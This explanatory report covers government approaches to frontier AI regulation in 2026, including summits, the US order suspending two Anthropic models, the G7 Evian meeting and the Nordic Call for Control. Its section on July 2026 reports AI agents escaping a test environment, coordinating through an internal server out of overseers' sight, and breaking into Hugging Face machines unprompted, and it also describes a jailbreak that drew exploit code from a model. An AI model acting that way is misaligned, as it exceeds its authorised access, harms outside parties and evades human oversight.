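# How European and Asian governments approach frontier AI regulation and deal with AI companies

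## What frontier AI is and how it reached heads of government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike older systems that did one job, such as recognising faces, a single frontier model can write software, answer questions about law or medicine, and translate. The leading models now also work as agents. Given a goal, they take many steps towards it without further help, running programs and using websites. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 probably no longer is. Lawmakers need a more stable definition, and the European Union chose one based on the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is rough, since developers keep getting more ability out of less computation.

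Very few companies, known as labs, build these models, largely because of the cost. The leading American firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and related infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (based in London but owned by Google's parent company), Meta, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX. China has DeepSeek, Z.AI, Alibaba and several others. President Donald Trump puts the American lead at around 18 months (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*), though The Straits Times reported that new Chinese models had narrowed the gap (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Europe's best-known lab is Mistral AI in Paris.

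A head of government in Berlin, Tokyo or Delhi therefore has to deal with foreign companies, and wants both access to their models and influence over how labs train them, what they test for and when they release them. Customers use most American frontier models over the internet, from data centres that the lab or a cloud company controls, so the owner or its government can cut a customer off. Mistral and many Chinese labs publish the weights of some models (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone can download and run. Downloading weights gives a government access to a model but no influence over the lab's decisions.

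### What a government can do about a foreign lab

Governments can bind foreign companies by law mainly when those companies sell in their markets. A parliament can require testing, documentation or incident reporting (telling the authorities about serious failures or misuse) as a condition of offering a model to its residents, and it can fine companies that do not comply. The EU's AI Act works this way and covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. However, no European parliament can halt a training run in California, and a foreign company, unlike a domestic one, can stay out of the market. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld from the EU a model that handled images as well as text and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A law's influence on foreign companies therefore depends a good deal on the size of the market it covers.

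Several governments have set up an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models and advises ministers. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). These institutes are most useful for pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Unless a law gives an institute more power, it can test only what a lab agrees to hand over, and it cannot block a release. In the United States, too, companies decide whether the government reviews their new models, under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, The Straits Times reported.

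A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. A lab can easily make the same promise to twenty governments at once. Each government gets a text that journalists, employees and investors can hold the company to, and perhaps a first draft of a later law.

Chips and data centres give some states much stronger leverage. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, factories in Taiwan make them, and the process depends on Dutch machines and South Korean memory. A state that hosts part of this supply chain can refuse to export. The United States has gone furthest. In June 2026, with no AI safety statute to invoke, it used export-control law against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users for a couple of weeks. A country outside the supply chain can only grant or refuse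 land, power and permits for data centres on its own soil, which gives it very little influence over the models inside them.

Some governments would rather join the American supply chain than bargain from outside it. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, under an American-led initiative called Pax Silica. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* lists the partners as Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is an EU member state.

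Governments can also spend. A ministry that buys AI services can set contract conditions on where data is stored or what auditors may see, and a supplier that refuses them loses the order. One order will rarely change how a lab trains its models for other customers. Investment is slower and aims to reduce dependence on foreign labs. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment, and the EU announced a €200 billion plan with €150 billion of it from large corporations, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Most of that money belonged to companies, which can change their plans.

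### Competition, safety and sovereignty

Leaders repeatedly cite competition, safety and AI sovereignty when they explain which of these tools they will use. Competition means having companies and an economy that do well out of AI, and not falling behind rivals. Safety means preventing serious harm, which may come from people who misuse a model, for instance to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or from loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use, build and govern AI without depending on a foreign state or company.

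Most leaders want all three, but steps towards one often undermine another. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, set competition against safety in September 2026 when he warned that rushed regulation could hand China an advantage, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The June order shows how safety can conflict with sovereignty. The Trump administration acted because it feared that users could get round the two models' cybersecurity safeguards, and customers abroad found that their access depended on a decision in Washington. Sovereignty can also conflict with competition. A ministry that buys only from a domestic lab, to avoid depending on an American one, may leave its officials with a weaker model than their counterparts elsewhere use.

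### The summits of 2023 to 2025

Heads of government began working together on frontier AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became popular. Japan, which held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies that year, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May. By the end of October, the G7 leaders had endorsed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks before and after release, publish what their models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents.

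Days later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, and it has been hard to get the two to agree on AI safety since.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, the Korean firms Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI). Each promised to publish a safety framework defining when a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below that threshold. On paper, this goes further than anything the governments had signed, but the companies set their own thresholds and no outside body can hold them to those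 thresholds.

By the Paris "Action" summit in February 2025, the subject had shifted, and 58 signatories endorsed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, sustainability, and avoiding market concentration. China, India and the EU signed. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation", The Brussels Times reported, while the British government cited the national interest, and its officials complained that there was too little in the text about national security and global governance.

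### The alarm of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Avcioglu (2026) summarised the company's later technical report in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's own research systems. They used an internal server for software packages as a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction. Once online, they found publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its data-processing machines, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity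 came from a research model that OpenAI had never released.

OpenAI noticed something suspicious on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Henrys reported in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that by then Hugging Face had published its own account of an attack by an autonomous agent system, and had guessed from the agent's skill that a frontier lab might be behind it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by calling for mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation.

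How much the incident proves is debatable. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions differed from those of its normal products and that no customer data was affected. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told reporters that his firm's agents already got comparable results without the latest models. If he is right, rules that apply only to a handful of labs will miss part of the danger. Others were troubled less by the agents' skill than by the fact that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

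On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where Coxon had previously worked, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that can build its own successors. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making models reliably pursue what people intend, known as alignment science, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports both statements and a qualification often omitted in retellings, that neither Coxon nor Hubinger thought current models could kill everyone.

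Coxon also told Axios that they had never seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. Coxon feared what the pressure to race would do later. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon had left after four months, before any company shares vested. This counts against the natural suspicion that the warning was advertising for a powerful product.

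Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The other was the Hugging Face attack, in which the aims of a swarm of agents had gone badly wrong. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that there was now something to study and even an extra year or two would help.

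The plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. The second step raises a problem under American competition law, because rivals that slow down together may look like a cartel, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that American labs could slow down and still keep their lead. Those controls might worry governments that depend on imported chips.

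Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said OpenAI intended to match the promise on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of the labs had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the means to pace development.

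### Trump's refusal

Trump had heard the case in person. *MS NOW* (Kommersant, 2026), citing the American broadcaster of that name, reported that Altman had sought him out at a Republican Party convention on 10 September to discuss AI's growing capabilities. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he called the idea a hoax. He cited China and also questioned the industry's motives, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, suspected the labs of wanting rules that would hobble newer rivals, and pointed out that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that the labs could slow down whenever they liked without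 anybody's permission.

Sacks's last point is weaker than it sounds, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others. That is why Amodei asked for coordination, with government help. The suspicion about motive is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, but it does not explain Coxon.

After a dinner with Amodei, Trump met executives at the White House on 29 September and signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", CNA reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". On 3 December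 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies now have deadlines, which most voluntary commitments lack, but the accord does not provide for a slowdown.

Congress may yet go further. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. It is unclear what the new majority will do, and it falls short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto.

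Trump has been blunter with other governments. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI, short for "super intelligence", the term his administration now prefers to AI. He acknowledged that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but said of foreign attempts to control it, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

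## The G7 summit at Evian and the US order that cut off foreign users

Foreign governments began asking for access to American models in April 2026, well before Trump's speech in Shenzhen. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so the company kept it off general sale. It gave the model to selected organisations through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything comparable.

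By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Reports differ on how far the programme had expanded abroad. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported that organisations in more than 15 countries already had Mythos and were using it to scan health, communications, power and water systems. An Axios article, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), reported that Anthropic had promised to expand access to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

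Governments had less access to Mythos. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations on it, and EU institutions openly demanded access, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026). A government could use the model to find holes in its own networks and to learn what its enemies would soon be able to do. Experts worried particularly about banks, many of which run old software, and the EU wanted to study that risk directly.

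### The order of 12 June

The voluntary order that Trump signed on 2 June let developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Ten days later, the administration turned to mandatory measures.

On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. For weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped Anthropic look for ways round Fable's safeguards.

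The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI developers would now have to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of their users.

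Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a process "grounded in technical facts".

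Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon technique's results. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept very little from foreigners that they could not get elsewhere. The administration could reply that there was still something to fix, since Anthropic later trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

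Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked for a few more days, apparently because it would reach many more people. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days.

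Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attached conditions that required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back, Sobhan reported. Anthropic also promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government testing. Washington therefore ended the month with more pre-deployment testing from Anthropic than the voluntary order of 2 June had secured. Other governments were in roughly the same position as on 11 June, but they now knew that their access could be cut off abruptly.

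### The working lunch of 17 June

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains, a French resort on Lake Geneva, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, had already told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the order might be a case of *l'arroseur arrosé* (the man soaked by his own hose), because it had forced companies everywhere, including American ones, to manage without the model.

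On the last day, Macron, the host, brought the leaders together with more than a dozen AI executives for a working lunch on "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". According to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), it was only the second time G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with company heads, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang.

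The other companies at the summit were much smaller. Newsday (2026) lists Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain, so every G7 country had at least one company there. Sarvam AI, an Indian firm, also attended. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, interprets the list as deliberate and as a sign that the other members regard dependence on the United States as a liability and want AI industries of their own. This is an inference from who was invited, but it is plausible because these firms could not have earned invitations for their models alone. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars, and neither could have replaced Fable 5 for a customer who lost it. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the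 ambition for domestic AI industries explicit when he urged the democracies to produce not only the best AI but also "the second most capable AI", a position China now holds.

Macron was the sharpest critic of the order. He told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials now recognised that frontier models could be dangerous, but called their response "strictly nationalist". His argument to Washington was mainly commercial. Nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be cut off at any moment, as Stargardter (2026) reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron agreed with Trump that authoritarian governments should not get the most advanced models, and wanted democracies' security agencies to cooperate directly so that the rule would not apply to allies.

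Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a much gentler line and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "We test planes before flying them," she said at the lunch, according to Reuters, adding that Europe and the United States already led the world in aviation safety and could do the same in AI. The analogy suits the Commission because European and American passengers fly in aircraft that regulators on both sides have checked. Von der Leyen also stressed that European and American financial systems are connected, which gives Washington a selfish reason to let European banks use the best defensive tools.

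Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, contributed little to the public argument. Financial Express reported that she spoke of cooperation among Western allies where new technology affects national security, but the remark it quoted was about the US-Iran agreement, which she said "clearly had a positive influence" on the mood. Perrone's long account of her closing press conference, *Meloni on the G7 summit in Évian*, covers Ukraine, Iran and Italian party politics but does not mention AI.

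The line that got the most attention came from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He added, in remarks the company released afterwards, "We develop the technology, and the citizens of the free world make the rules." He proposed an international forum to agree standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate. But he also told them that OpenAI was an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States", as Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported. That second remark mattered more to European leaders in June 2026, because a US order had just cut off a competitor's product in Europe.

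Axios also obtained remarks by the other two executives. Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States in close cooperation with other democracies. All three executives therefore favoured common standards, but none could promise the continued access that the other leaders most wanted, because the Commerce Department controlled that decision. Trump met Amodei in public for the first time since the order and said that talks with Anthropic were "going fine" (Holland, Jackson and Rozen, 2026, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*).

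### The trusted partners scheme

On the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner, representatives of several countries had discussed a way round the order with American officials, mainly Lutnick. They discussed letting selected "trusted partners" outside the United States use the restricted models. The Financial Times broke the story, and three diplomatic sources confirmed it to Rose and colleagues.

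The sources left open the most important term, "partner", which they said could mean a country or a company. A partner country could presumably have shared access among its ministries, its cyber agency and perhaps its banks. If the partners were companies, Washington could have approved one foreign bank and refused another in the same country without consulting their government. Partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, which would not have helped ordinary foreign customers who had lost Fable 5.

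American officials made no public commitments. A White House official said only that there was "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Macron discussed options with Amodei and, after the lunch, predicted progress within weeks.

Progress came within weeks, but not through the scheme. The "trusted" organisations that got Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. Four days later the Commerce Department dropped the controls, which removed the most pressing reason for a special arrangement. Foreign organisations that wanted Mythos could get it only through Glasswing, and Anthropic was still working out with the US government which international partners to admit. In early July the Commission hoped to "intensify" its talks with Anthropic about joining, and meanwhile had access to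 OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Ya Libnan. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, was still asking for trusted partners to have a say in how the controls worked "rather than having something that gets imposed".

The scheme seems to have lapsed as a G7 arrangement, with no criteria, list of members or text. Washington kept its discretion and used it on other labs too. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full release.

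### What the G7 put in writing

The leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, by Macron's count, on subjects from Ebola to critical minerals. None was about frontier AI, which got a single paragraph in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on productivity and jobs, with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". They also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more to existing G7 bodies.

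The paragraph contains nothing about access for allies, testing before release or duties on labs, and it gives every task to an existing body. Its limited scope probably explains why all seven leaders, including Trump, could accept it. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported it as guests. Bitter also quotes an agreement at Evian on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That wording is not in the growth statement and presumably comes from another of the nine statements.

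Macron claimed more at the closing press conference, saying that the democracies had agreed to build a platform over the coming months where they would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security risks (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). He said ministers would meet in September to finalise it.

The digital ministers did not meet until 20 October, and they met online. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said he was talking to foreign counterparts about an organisation to deal with AI safety (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The French minister who chaired the meeting issued a chair's statement, which carries less weight than a joint declaration. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (Akinai,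 2026) describes the statement in detail, using the Japanese government's translation.

The statement separated cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control from deliberate misuse, for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The British government's summary of the ministers' previous meeting, in May, had mentioned cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats but not loss of control. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model goes on the market, and the statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported that the ministers discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk.

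The ministers discussed creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response if something serious happened quickly, but they did not set one up. Such a group would be useful because four separate G7 groups, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, already deal with parts of the problem. Otherwise, the ministers preferred to rely on existing work, such as the international network of AI measurement bodies and the voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, and they expected developers to cooperate voluntarily. The United States took part in the meeting. Akinai's account includes no revival of the trusted partners scheme and no measure that would prevent another order like that of 12 June.

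### Sovereignty before and after the order

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reported, and Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, warned that countries would be making a mistake if they learned nothing from the disruption. The episode has a reputation as the moment when European sovereignty became more than a slogan, but the dates give little support to the claim that it changed policy.

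The Commission had unveiled its technology sovereignty package earlier in June, before the order. It proposed laws to strengthen Europe's own cloud, AI and semiconductor industries and reduce reliance on the large American firms. The Commission had also published plans for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres that would give Europe computing power under its own control. Bitter cites several programmes as evidence of the drive for independence, including InvestAI, the EU investment plan from the Paris summit sixteen months earlier, and PROQCIMA, a French quantum-computing programme from 2024. Bitter says the order "accelerated" a demand already present in G7 discussions.

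At Evian, Macron promised to increase funding for French AI companies as insurance in case cooperation among the democracies broke down. This is the clearest case of a leader presenting new money as an answer to the order. The Commission launched a call for tenders in July, according to The National (2026), but public bodies do not usually respond within a month, so the tender more likely carried out existing plans. In August, von der Leyen told French employers that cheap imported energy, open trade, growing access to the Chinese market and American strategic protection had "all disappeared", which was an argument for self-reliance on much wider grounds than a blocked AI model.

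Governments were also moving closer to the United States. In late June, according to Ya Libnan, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, although no EU member had signed its declaration in November. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to prepare a regular technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said beforehand that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation." The Commission was defending its right to regulate American models, and that same week it was asking for access to one.

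Canada also hedged by renewing its AI security partnership with Britain on 13 October, during a visit by Solomon to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

The order gave sovereignty policies a vivid justification and, in France at least, some extra money, but the main European plans already existed. It is too early to judge the results, since data centres take years to build and none of the money promised in June could have produced a rival to Fable 5 by December. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had meanwhile decided to join Pax Silica, work with the American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

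## Finland, Norway and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway are outside the G7 and have no frontier labs. On 21 September 2026, as leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Twenty countries and the European Commission backed it from the start. Its main demand is mandatory testing before release, which the G7 leaders had left out of their growth statement in June.

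### How the Call came about

The idea spread by text message. Støre wrote to Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in," according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, The Wall Street Journal, 2026). Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland, and Macron's government was asking the UN Security Council to take up the subject.

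Støre said he was responding to the labs' own warnings, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The launch came nine days after Amodei's essay. Støre wanted governments to make clear that they expected technology companies to take responsibility, and said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that let people keep control. Stubb said AI would be the most important technology in human history. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), he saw a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperation. The published text contains no call for a slowdown.

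Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, made the plainest argument from a small state's point of view. When an interviewer at NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, asked what an appeal would change, Micaelsen more or less conceded that it might not change much. But he said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech about AI-enabled fraud, follows the same reasoning. The speaker said Norway was strengthening its own defences, but "we cannot do this alone", since criminals work across borders. By joining others, a small state can hope to gain some influence over companies it could not move alone, and access to testing expertise it could not otherwise afford.

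Norway had made less progress at home. In October its government was still working on an AI safety strategy, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026).

### The three demands

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the official text and is about 250 words long without the signatures. It addresses its demands to companies, governments and UN members.

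The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators "sufficient access to assess risks". Only lawmakers can make testing mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to legislate. They also did not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or what happens to a model that fails. "Sufficient access" could mean only sending prompts to the finished product, which mostly shows how well its safeguards work, or it could mean access like an employee's, which Amodei had promised and which lets evaluators study the model without those safeguards. Pre-deployment testing also does not cover models that labs use internally and never release. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, came from such a model.

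Under the call, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". The text does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or specify whether reports go to the public or only to other governments. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and a signatory, told reporters on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A working system would have to settle whether the Australian government should be told of such an incident within hours or weeks, and whether the Kenyan government should be told at all. The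 leaders also did not say who would pay for testing expertise in countries such as Kenya and Moldova.

The statement's most ambitious demand is that UN members "explore" creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement is not binding, sets up no agency and specifies no thresholds. A capability threshold is also harder to define than the EU's computation threshold, because what a model can do can be learned only by testing, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

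Even the purpose of convening states is open to interpretation. According to a summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB, which NRK published, the institution would summon states that cross the limits. Under the official text, it would bring states together after someone crosses a limit. A government with a large lab might well refuse a summons but attend a meeting about a breach.

The supporters have different kinds of institution in mind. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body, a name that recalls the Financial Stability Board. He once chaired that board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. An AI version of the IAEA would need inspectors with the right to enter AI labs. A body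 like the Financial Stability Board could start sooner, but it would depend on national governments to carry out its recommendations.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-two people signed at the launch. The European countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa also joined. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. Both Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed for Finland, which probably explains why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Sweden, the largest Nordic country, was not among the first signatories, and no company signed.

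The statement stayed open to other leaders, but it is harder to establish who joined later. On 28 October Støre and Stubb held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Romania's foreign minister offered his country's expertise at the meeting. Those who attended did not necessarily endorse the statement, so the number of signatories may not be 31.

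France is the most confusing case because it is unclear whether it ever joined the Nordic statement. It had not signed by 24 September, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), which suggested that some absent governments would rather launch their own text than sign someone else's. That fits France, which produced its own Paris Call in November.

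Britain had a similar motive. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to work out safety standards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when it hopes to conclude a Manchester Compact on human control of AI. He was due to present his ideas at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

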